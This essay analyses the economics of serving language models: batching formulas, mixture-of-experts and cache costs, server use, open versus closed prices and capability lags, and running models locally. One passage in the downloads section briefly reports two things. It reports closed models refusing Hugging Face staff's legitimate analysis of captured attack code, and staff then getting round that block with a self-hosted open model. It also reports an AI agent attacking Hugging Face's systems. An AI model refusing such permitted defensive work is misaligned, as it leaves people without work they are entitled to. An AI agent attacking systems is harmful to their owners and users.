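Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch AI worked out how much this saves. The calculation in Erdil (2025), *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with a simple case: one chip, a model that uses all its weights for every token, and conversations short enough that the KV cache doesn't matter. Each pass then involves two jobs:

time to read the weights = p × N ÷ B

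time to do the arithmetic = 2 × N × b ÷ C

- N is the number of parameters.
- p is the number of bytes each parameter occupies, which is 2 at 16 bits.
- B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second.
- b is the batch size, the number of requests in the pass.
- C is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second.

The second formula includes a factor of 2 because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The chip can read the next weights while it calculates with the current ones, so a pass takes as long as the slower of the two tasks.

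The reading time doesn't depend on b. With a small batch, the arithmetic units spend most of the pass waiting for weights, and another user adds nothing to the time. With a very large batch, the arithmetic is the slower job, and another user delays everyone. The efficient batch size, b*, is where the two times are equal:

p × N ÷ B = 2 × N × b* ÷ C

b* = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

N cancels out, so b* depends on the chip and the precision of the weights but not on the size of the model.

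Nvidia lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 TB per second and its 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. The second figure assumes that half the weights are zero and the chip can skip them. Ordinary models get half that speed, about 989 trillion operations per second, so b* = 2 × 989 ÷ (2 × 3.35), or about 295.

The table applies the formulas to a model with 8 billion parameters, which fits on one H100. It uses Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour.

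| Requests in the batch | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 209 | $2.65 |
| 10 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 2,090 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 20,900 | $0.027 |
| 295 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 61,800 | $0.009 |
| 590 | 9.5 ms | 105 | 61,800 | $0.009 |

A user alone on a server pays for nearly 300 times as much chip time per token as a user in a full batch of 295 requests, but gets answers no faster. Beyond 295 requests, the cost per token stops falling and everyone's answers slow down, so an operator with more customers should add another machine.

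Newer chips have a similar ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. Pope puts it at around 300 on most GPUs and says it has changed little because both have increased substantially from one generation to the next. The specifications of Nvidia's GB200 chips in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) give a ratio of about 310 at 4 bits.

### Mixture-of-experts models need more users

In a mixture-of-experts model, each read of an expert's weights serves fewer users, because their tokens mostly go to different experts. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, so each expert processes about one token in 56. In a batch of 300 tokens, that is only about five tokens each time the chip reads an expert's weights. Giving every expert 300 tokens would take about 300 × 56 = 16,800 simultaneous requests.

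Balancing the whole model takes fewer requests, because some of K3's weights process every token. Pope's rule is to multiply 300 by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 27 for K3 and gives roughly 8,100 requests. In his own example, DeepSeek-V3, Pope arrives at two to three thousand requests, but he assumes the model uses one expert in eight. The parameter counts he quotes, 37 billion active out of 700 billion, imply a ratio of 19 and therefore nearly 5,700 requests.

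Small groups save surprisingly little on the experts. If the router chose at random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a batch of b requests uses would be:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/56)^b

One request uses 1.8% of K3's experts in each layer. Ten requests handled together use 16%, so the chip reads about nine times as many experts as it would for one. A hundred requests use 84%, which is less than half of what the chip would read if it handled them separately. At 300 requests the chip reads almost all the experts, so further requests add almost no reading.

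Someone using K3 alone needs only the active weights, which reduces the reading and the arithmetic in the same proportion. Serving that person alone therefore still costs about 300 times as much as serving them in a full batch, but the number of other users needed to reach the lowest cost changes.

In practice the number is smaller, because servers must also process prompts. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so a long prompt needs a lot of arithmetic for each reading of the weights. Servers can do this work when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters and 32 billion active ones, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, larger batches stopped saving money at about 870 users, compared with more than 9,000 under Pope's rule. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the number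 fell to 130.

### Long conversations and fast replies

A larger batch doesn't reduce the cost per token of reading the KV cache, because each conversation has its own cache. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of 360 KB per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens has a cache of 36 GB, while the weights take up 244 GB. With more than about seven such conversations in a batch, the chip spends more time reading caches than weights. At $2 an hour per chip, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens generated, however many people share the server.

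The memory used by the caches also limits how many users a machine can serve at once. *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that the same amount of memory can hold 128 conversations of up to 8,000 tokens but only 16 of up to 64,000. Erdil expects DeepSeek-V3, whose cache takes up only about 60 KB per token, to be around six times cheaper than Mistral Large 2 for long conversations if users accept slow replies.

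The other reason to use smaller batches is speed. Large models run on several chips, and with a smaller batch these chips exchange fewer partial results and read fewer caches. A provider can also increase speed by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip reads fewer weights. In the table above, a batch of ten is no faster for each user than a batch of 295 because the table covers only the simple case of one chip and no cache.

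Adding chips speeds up the model only up to a point, because every exchange of data between them takes time, even if the amount of data is tiny. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and Erdil counts four exchanges in each, or 320 per token. Each takes at least 6.8 microseconds, plus about 4 microseconds to start the next calculation. That adds up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would limit the speed to about 290 tokens per second even if reading the weights took no time. Exchanges among more chips take longer, so adding chips eventually makes the model slower. With 8-bit weights, Erdil puts the maximum speed at 152 tokens per second, reached with 24 H100s.

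Providers therefore have to trade speed against price. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, some offer fast modes that deliver tokens at 2.5 times the normal speed for six times the price. Pope thinks these modes are faster and more expensive mainly because they use smaller batches. He doesn't expect a very slow mode to be much cheaper than the normal one, because in a large batch, most of the cost is the arithmetic and cache reading that each user needs regardless of batch size.

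All this makes the advantage of sharing less than 300-fold. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, one of Erdil's best compromises between speed and price is a batch of 136 users on 13 H100s. Each user gets 83 tokens per second at a cost of 70 cents per million tokens. By the simple formula, a lone user would pay at least $23 per million tokens, or 33 times as much.

The gap narrows again if the price of a request includes its prompt. A long prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy by itself, so a lone user processes it almost as efficiently as a large server does. Erdil estimates that a prompt token costs about a third as much as a generated one. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the lone user would pay about 2.5 cents and the sharing user about a quarter of a cent. A price ratio of ten is therefore more realistic for this kind of request, although the ratio would be closer to 33 for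 short questions with long answers.

### How well the calculation matches real providers

Erdil compared a simple version of the calculation with the speeds and prices of companies that served Llama 3 in 2024. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips delivered about 400 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Both speeds were within a factor of two of the calculated maximum. Prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

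The calculation also implies that speed falls with the square root of a model's size. Starting from 400 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters, it predicts 135 for 70 billion and 56 for 405 billion, which agrees with the speeds the leading providers achieved. It also predicts that doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20%. This is consistent with the performance of Groq's chips, which have about 24 times the H100's bandwidth but served models only two to three times as fast.

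The full version at first matched the market less well. The leading provider of Llama 3 70B offered a better combination of speed and price than was possible under the calculation, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding, the drafting technique that also speeds up K3, or something similar. That can halve the time per token, which is enough to remove the discrepancy. The explanation is reasonable, but the match then depends on an assumption about how the provider worked. Erdil also used the market data to estimate how much customers value speed, so the batch sizes derived from the calculation are not independent predictions.

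Epoch AI later compared a similar calculation with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that it overestimated performance by a factor of five on average, though by less on the busiest systems. The calculation fit the measurements best when Epoch AI assumed that chips achieved 65% of their listed arithmetic speed but only 30% of their listed bandwidth, and that other delays added 5 milliseconds per token.

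These errors are large for planning a data centre, but they don't weaken the case for sharing. If bandwidth falls further short of its listed value than arithmetic does, reading weights makes up more of the cost, and the efficient batch is larger. Epoch AI's two percentages would make it 2.2 times as large. Pope likewise says that operators generally take the theoretical batch and "maybe double or triple it".

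### Keeping the machine busy

A shared machine also spends less time idle. Its owner pays for it around the clock, so each hour of use costs less when the machine is in use for more of the day. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Nvidia's A800, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, costs about $0.79 an hour to own, or $19 a day. The estimate covers the chip, electricity and maintenance, but not the rest of the server or the staff.

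If someone buys an A800 and uses it for two hours a day, each hour of use costs $9.50. If a company shares the same chip among customers and keeps it busy 60% of the time, or 14.4 hours a day, each hour of use costs $1.32. The individual buyer therefore pays about seven times as much per hour of use. Batching makes each request another ten times cheaper for the company, as in the previous example, so the individual buyer would pay about 70 times as much per request.

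Rental companies charge more than their costs. Zhuang and colleagues found cloud prices of $2.82 to $5.64 an hour for comparable chips. At the lowest of these prices, buying a chip is cheaper than renting one if it is in use more than 28% of the time, or nearly seven hours a day.

The example's 60% utilisation is a realistic target but not a typical result. *MOLT* (2026), a paper on using spare memory in AI services, describes a platform that adds and removes machines with a default target of 60% utilisation. Demand peaks during working hours and falls at night. *ROSE* (2026), a paper on using spare capacity for training, reports that GPUs in services sized for peak demand used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. Some of that shortfall comes from time the GPUs spent reading weights rather than sitting idle.

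Unpopular models waste the most server capacity. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three weeks of requests for 89 models at the Chinese company Alibaba and found that the median active model had no requests in 96% of hours. Turning a model off between requests isn't easy, because restarting it can take minutes. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a restart time of more than four minutes for one large model at Ant Group, another Chinese company.

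Operators can reduce this waste by running several models in turn on the same chips. Different models are often busy at different times, so total demand is steadier than demand for any one of them. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17.7% of the GPUs at Alibaba had been serving just 1.35% of the requests. A system that switches models between tokens cut the number of GPUs needed for a group of models from 1,192 to 213. Shi and colleagues keep idle models in the server's ordinary memory, from which a model can be reloaded in about four seconds. They calculate that this could free as much as 38% of the time on 1,100 cards that serve less popular models.

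A company with thousands of machines can average out demand in this way, but a person with one machine can't. The company benefits most if its customers all want the same few models.

### When one owner can fill a server

The savings from batching depend on how many requests are processed at once, not how many people send them. A programmer running fifty AI agents at once, or a hospital summarising thousands of records overnight, can fill a batch on a private machine.

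Zhuang and colleagues, who work for a medical software company, tested this on two A800 GPUs. They gave several models the same 2,993 medical tasks and varied how many ran in parallel. One model with 32 billion parameters took 1,387 seconds with eight tasks at a time, 422 seconds with 64 and 378 seconds with 128. The cost of the whole set fell from 61 cents to 17, with most of the saving achieved by the time 64 tasks ran at once. Each answer appeared more slowly, however, dropping from 31 tokens per second with eight tasks to 7 with 128. That delay would be annoying in a chat window but doesn't matter for tasks left to run overnight.

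Owners with steady work can therefore recover the price of their hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) compares buying a machine to run an open-weight model with paying for a closed model through an API, assuming the machine runs at full capacity during business hours. A $2,000 graphics card running a model of about 30 billion parameters would pay for itself within about three months. A $240,000 machine running Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, would take nearly nine months if it replaced Claude 4 Opus, then one of the most expensive models, and almost six years if it replaced GPT-5.

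These estimates leave out staff and maintenance, and API prices have changed since. The assumption about how much the machine is used matters even more. At full capacity, the Kimi machine would produce about 500 million tokens a month. A buyer who needed a tenth of that would take more than fifty years to save $240,000 compared with GPT-5's price, and the machine would be obsolete long before then.

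A single user can also choose hardware that suits them better than an H100. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a single user. The H100 achieved only 27% of its listed bandwidth, because it kept waiting for the computer's main processor to start the next step. The L4, a slower and cheaper chip, achieved 81% of its own. Speculative decoding also helps a single user, because checking the draft uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, but it doesn't help a server with a full batch, where those units are already busy.

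### Who runs the shared server

In these formulas, the savings depend on the speed of the chip, the size of the weights and the number of requests, not on who owns the model. Any operator with enough customers can get them, and it needs fewer customers than the largest companies have. Pope calculates that a system with batches of 2,000 produces about 128,000 tokens per second, or roughly a thousandth of the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini. By his rule, K3 would need batches about four times as large, which would still be a tiny fraction of Gemini's traffic. Beyond that size, an operator has to add machines to serve more customers, and its batches don't get any cheaper.

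A cloud company, or a group of universities with enough users between them, could therefore serve a popular open-weight model about as cheaply as its developer could. The developer of a closed model can fill its servers more easily because it keeps the weights private, so everyone who wants the model must use it there or through an approved cloud company. But even if every developer published its weights, the cost of computing would still give users a reason to share servers.

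## Where models run when their weights are public

Open-weight models offer a way to test this prediction. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, so nobody needs to keep them on a guarded server. If most people who use such models still send their requests to a data centre, protecting the weights can't be the reason.

### What DeepSeek reported about its own servers

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and also sells access to them. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) describes a day of selling access to V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

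According to The Decoder, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, or 1,814 chips in all. In 24 hours they processed 608 billion tokens of input and generated 168 billion tokens of output. According to DeepSeek's text, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, one machine averaged about 73,700 tokens per second when processing prompts, or 14,800 when generating answers. Each answer appeared at 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a machine generating answers had about 700 in progress at once, and the whole service had more than 90,000.

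At 8 bits per weight, V3 is 671 GB and fits on two of these machines, so DeepSeek didn't need 1,814 chips just to hold the model. It spread the experts over many more chips so that each chip held only a few and applied them to tokens from many users. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025) explains that this allowed larger batches, and that the system hid the delays of sending data between machines by continuing to calculate during the transfers.

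At an assumed rate of $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips for the day would have cost $87,072, or about 30 cents per million output tokens and 6 cents per million input tokens. If DeepSeek had charged R1's price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027, for a profit of 545% of the rental cost, or 85% of revenue.

Its actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. The costs covered only the rent of the chips, not staff, research or training. DeepSeek moved machines to research and training at night, when demand fell, so it didn't count those hours as a cost of serving customers. A hosting company with no research of its own would have to pay for those hours.

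### Outside companies can do the same

Other firms can get similar results from the same weights. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's model on 96 H100 chips in 12 rented machines. Each machine generated 22,300 tokens per second for about 20 cents per million tokens, roughly a fifth of what DeepSeek's own API charged.

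The team's machines generated text faster than DeepSeek's, but under easier conditions. The test used prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's figures came from real traffic, in which the average conversation took up nearly 5,000 tokens of cache. The team could also work from DeepSeek's published description. Even so, the test shows that an outsider with enough chips could serve the model at a cost well below the developer's price.

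Newer models need more chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, eight times the minimum. Spreading the experts in each layer evenly over 64 chips puts 14 on each chip, which leaves more memory for conversations and so allows larger batches. Even at $2 an hour per chip, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, 64 accelerators would cost $1.1 million a year.

InferenceX, a continuing series of hardware tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, shows how much large systems save. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, a rack of 72 connected GB200 chips serves R1 at 54 tokens per second per user for 8.2 cents per million tokens, compared with 59 cents on H100s at the same speed. At 77 tokens per second, the rack's cost rises only to 9.1 cents. These figures count input and output tokens together and assume the costs of a very large cloud company, so a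 small host would pay more. The rack is the cheapest way to run R1, but it is the size of a wardrobe and few organisations would have enough work to keep it fully used.

Programs that write code give large hosts another advantage. These programs resend the same long conversation with a little added each time, so a server can reuse most of its earlier work if it has kept that work in a cache. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* explains that performance then depends partly on how much cache the system can store and how well it directs each request to a machine that already holds the matching cache. For K3, Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, but 30 cents per million for those already in the cache.

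### Who downloads and who rents

Most downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights, are of very small models. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026); K3 is about 7,000 times as large. A later Hugging Face report, summarised in 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), found that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads to date, and models with more than 100 billion for 1%.

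That 1% is a poor measure of how much people use large models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. That is about 85 per second, so most of them must come from software that fetches the file automatically. The model also converts text into numbers that programs can compare, for instance in a search engine, rather than writing answers. Hugging Face found a much smaller difference among the ten most popular models in each size class, where models of 1 to 9 billion parameters got only about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion.

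Download counts also leave out nearly everyone who uses a model through a host. A hosting company can download K3 once and serve it to a million customers, none of whom appear in Hugging Face's figures. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is about twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, and more than fifty times what DeepSeek handled on one day in 2025.

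Use of open models has also grown on other services. Mozilla found that in August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to the model and host they choose, had open weights, and DeepSeek overtook Google as the model developer with the most requests. Open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June on Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites figures from the data company Databricks showing that the open-weight share of its business customers' tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

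These platforms attract customers who like to compare models, so their data probably overstates open models' share of overall use. Token counts are also a poor measure of spending, since open models are usually cheaper. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers handle about 88% of US companies' API use in finished products. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and argues that this concentration is a risk.

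Some organisations run large models themselves. After an AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyse the captured code with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. They finished the analysis by running a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. Hobbyists also download heavily compressed versions of the largest models. The number of Hugging Face listings in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal machines, grew more than fivefold in seven months, though that count includes small models.

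In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common difficulty with open models was the cost of computing, which 27% mentioned. 24% mentioned maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment, while only 17% thought the models weren't good enough. Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than current users to complain about operational problems, but no more likely to complain about cost. They may find it worth paying a hosting company to keep the model running, even if this saves them no money on chips.

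### What the difference in price shows

Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. The table lists prices reported in the second half of 2026. The prices for GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), those for the other Claude models from 龙, and the price for K3 from SemiAnalysis.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
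| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | $5 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Closed | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 |

In September, Mozilla compared models' prices with their scores on a general index of ability. The best open model scored two points below Fable 5 at 30% of its price, and three points below the top closed model at 60% of its price. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a test of one narrow skill, designing web pages, at less than a tenth of the price.

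Part of the price difference, though not necessarily all of it, may be profit from secrecy. Any company with enough accelerators can offer an open model if the licence allows it, and can undercut a rival that charges far more than its costs. Customers who want Fable 5 don't have that choice of hosts.

Open-model prices remain above the cost of the chips despite competition. DeepSeek was charging about five times LMSYS's estimate of that cost in 2025, and in August 2026 it raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Some of that margin pays for staff and for machines that stand idle when demand is low.

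Closed models may also cost more to run. Fable 5, whose size is secret, could be several times as large as K3, or it could be smaller and very profitable. Its price also has to help pay for research and training. Moonshot has such costs too, but a company that follows the leaders can spend less on finding out what works. Cloutier and colleagues describe how other developers identify the main advances in a new closed model, work out how its developer achieved them and reproduce them.

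Customers may be paying for better answers. Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 points on a test of professional work that uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. That advantage is modest, but a law firm might be happy to pay for it. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they prefer Fable for daily work, partly because they like Anthropic's software.

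The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. K3 uses its highest level of reasoning effort by default. If it uses three times as many tokens as Fable 5 for the same task, most of the saving disappears.

Anthropic's own prices are another reason for caution. Its most expensive model in the table costs ten times as much as its cheapest, though both are closed, and the cheapest costs about the same as GLM-5.2. A model's size and quality clearly affect its price a great deal, whoever holds the weights. The comparison is consistent with a large profit on closed models, but it can't establish how large.

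### How long the lead lasts

The commercial value of secret weights depends on how soon someone publishes the weights of an equally good model. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. It compares them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

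The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open model matching it. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Single comparisons are rough, because K2.6's plausible range, 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. Mozilla found a similar lag of 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

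Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind a private programming test called WeirdML, used 17 sets of tests, eight private and nine public. For each set, the team chose a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to reach each target and the first open one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

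A likely explanation is that open-model developers train more heavily on material that resembles public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Their models would then do better on those tests than on new problems. The team suspects that the gap is even wider in real work, because large closed-model companies have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

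Several weaknesses in the private tests could make the gap look larger than it is. Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosts' software may lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in one private mathematics test, and in another test the questions pass through closed developers' servers. The most recent open model in the discussion is DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, so the results may also miss later progress. I still expect the private tests to be the better guide for a customer with unusual problems. A lag of four to ten months is a reasonable reading of the evidence.

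Release dates also understate the lead. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, Anthropic had the model for 114 days before it released Fable 5. A developer can use its model internally from the start, before competitors have access and can begin to learn from its answers.

A lead of a few months over open models can still be worth a lot of money. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025, while open models were catching up fastest. They also calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, so customers who want the best model have often moved to a newer one by the time an open model matches its predecessor.

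The value of any one set of weights falls quickly, however. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, halving roughly every eight months. Businesses have also begun to send simple tasks to cheap models and keep expensive ones for difficult work, according to 龙. Secrecy therefore protects the most revenue when a model is new and customers need abilities that no open model has yet.

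Publishing the weights would immediately end that period of exclusive sales. Seven outside companies, for example, offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, all through APIs. Public weights let many firms compete to host a large model and let customers switch hosts, but most customers still have to use somebody's data centre.

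## How much can be done on a personal computer or phone

A gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory can hold only 2% of Kimi K3's files, but it can hold an entire model with 30 billion parameters. Models of that size have improved quickly, and by 2025 the best of them did about as well on standard tests as the strongest closed models had done a year or less before.

### One graphics card

Epoch AI measured this lag using scores up to August 2025. It first calculated the largest model that would fit on a single graphics card at 4 bits per weight, with room for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The limit was about 40 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost less than $2,500. It then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open models within that limit and another to those of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance between the two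 lines.

| Measure | What it is based on | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes on which of two answers is better | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%. By then the best closed model had reached 87%.

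Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this, because users there ask their own questions. But the gap on LM Arena was narrowing, since small models were gaining about 125 points a year and the best models 80.

Long answers also take up memory. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which on Epoch AI's assumptions raises the KV cache from about 7 GB to 16 GB. A model with 32 billion parameters would then need about 35 GB in all, more than the card has. The owner would have to choose a smaller model or one with a more compact cache.

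### A laptop with 128 GB

Some laptops have much more memory than a graphics card, though the memory is slower. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, looks for the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro available at each of five dates. Each model had to fit in memory and produce at least 5 tokens per second. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, while its memory bandwidth rose by about half. The models' scores come from the current version of the Artificial Analysis index.

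| Date | Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 47 |

The dip in March 2025 looks like a mistake, since Qwen 2.5 was still available and scored higher. It doesn't affect the overall rise, which the article describes as a doubling every 10.7 months, though a model that scores 40 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 20.

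Much of the improvement came from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The older models in the table use all their weights, so the laptop had to read about 40 GB per token and generated 8 to 12 tokens per second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has more parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them per token, and it runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second.

DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on a laptop only after heavy quantization. This version stores most of the experts' weights in about 2 bits each and keeps the more sensitive parts at 8 bits. The file is 80.8 GB, an average of 2.3 bits per weight. The score of 47 is for the full-precision model running on a server. According to the article's estimates, 4-bit copies typically lose one to three points, and the laptop version loses slightly more.

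That loss could knock V4 Flash out of first place. Qwen3.6 27B, released the same week, scored 46 at full precision and takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it would fit on the RTX 5090 with plenty of memory left for a conversation. By spring 2026, then, a very expensive laptop offered little or no advantage over a good graphics card on this index.

Both kinds of machine slow down as a conversation grows. On recent MacBooks, speed falls by 30% to 50% after about 10,000 tokens, and the larger mixture-of-experts models become barely practical beyond 64,000. Laptops therefore handle short questions much more easily than long documents.

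### How many questions a local model can answer

Index scores don't show how often a local model would be good enough for what people ask. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tried to measure this with more than a million questions. Half a million were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, taken from the public WildChat collection. Another half million were reasoning questions, mostly in science, mathematics and computing, and the remaining 38,500 came from two academic tests. The researchers removed duplicates and prompts longer than 32,000 characters, and kept only English prompts from WildChat. None of the questions had follow-ups.

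The study counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters. This definition is generous, since it includes gpt-oss-120B, whose weights take up 63 GB.

For the reasoning and academic questions, success meant matching a reference answer. Most chat prompts have no single correct answer, so another AI model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. A win or a tie counted as success.

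Local models could handle 88.7% of the questions if someone picked the best answer from more than twenty models each time. The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, succeeded on 71.3%. The best local model in 2023 would have succeeded on 23.2%.

The lower figure is more useful for someone choosing a model, because the higher one partly reflects luck. One of the academic tests has ten options per question. If twenty models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time, but a real system has to choose a model before knowing which one will be right.

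Even the 71.3% figure depends on a fairly easy test of chat. On the WildChat prompts, gpt-oss-120B won or tied 89% of the time, while OpenAI's own GPT-5, then one of the strongest closed models, did so 82% of the time against the same opponent. Yet on the reasoning questions, GPT-5 scored 83% and gpt-oss-120B 65%. The rankings probably differ because many everyday prompts don't need a very strong model, and the judge's preferences between good replies are a poor measure of ability. Nearly half of the WildChat prompts were about arts, entertainment and media.

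Success also depends on the subject. In architecture and engineering, at least one local model succeeded on 99% of the chat prompts but only about 41% of the reasoning questions. An architect could reasonably use a local model to draft a letter to a client but want a stronger one to check a calculation.

### Why long tasks are harder

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, for instance by running a program, reading the error message and trying again, so a small difference in reliability per step has a large effect on the whole task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task about 60% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the task only about 8% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but a weaker model may be worse at noticing them.

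In a small test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave agents 80 command-line tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks. On a Mac with 128 GB, gpt-oss-120B completed 28% of the command-line tasks, although it had answered 71% of the single questions. The questions and the command-line tasks differ in more than length, so the number of steps can't explain the whole gap, but success on single questions is clearly a poor guide to success as an agent.

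Running the models on the Mac reduced accuracy only slightly. MiniMax-M2.5, the best model in the test, completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on a server with eight H100s, a difference of about two tasks. The gap was this small even though the researchers had compressed the model to fit the Mac.

But the Mac took about 11 times as long as the server, so an hour's work for the server would take the Mac about 11 hours. Some people won't mind this if the task can run overnight, but a programmer waiting for each result probably will.

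### Phones and the division of work

A phone has much less memory than a laptop, and a model has to share it with the operating system and other apps. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 60 GB per second. Running the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the phone took 37 seconds per question and got 38% right. The Mac took 3.5 seconds and got 44.5% right with the same model. The phone used far less power but was too slow for many chatbot uses.

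Products can get around these limits by running a small model on the device and sending harder requests to a server. Apple divides its current models this way. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, the larger of Apple's two on-device models, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. It accepts text, images and speech, and Apple scheduled it for autumn 2026.

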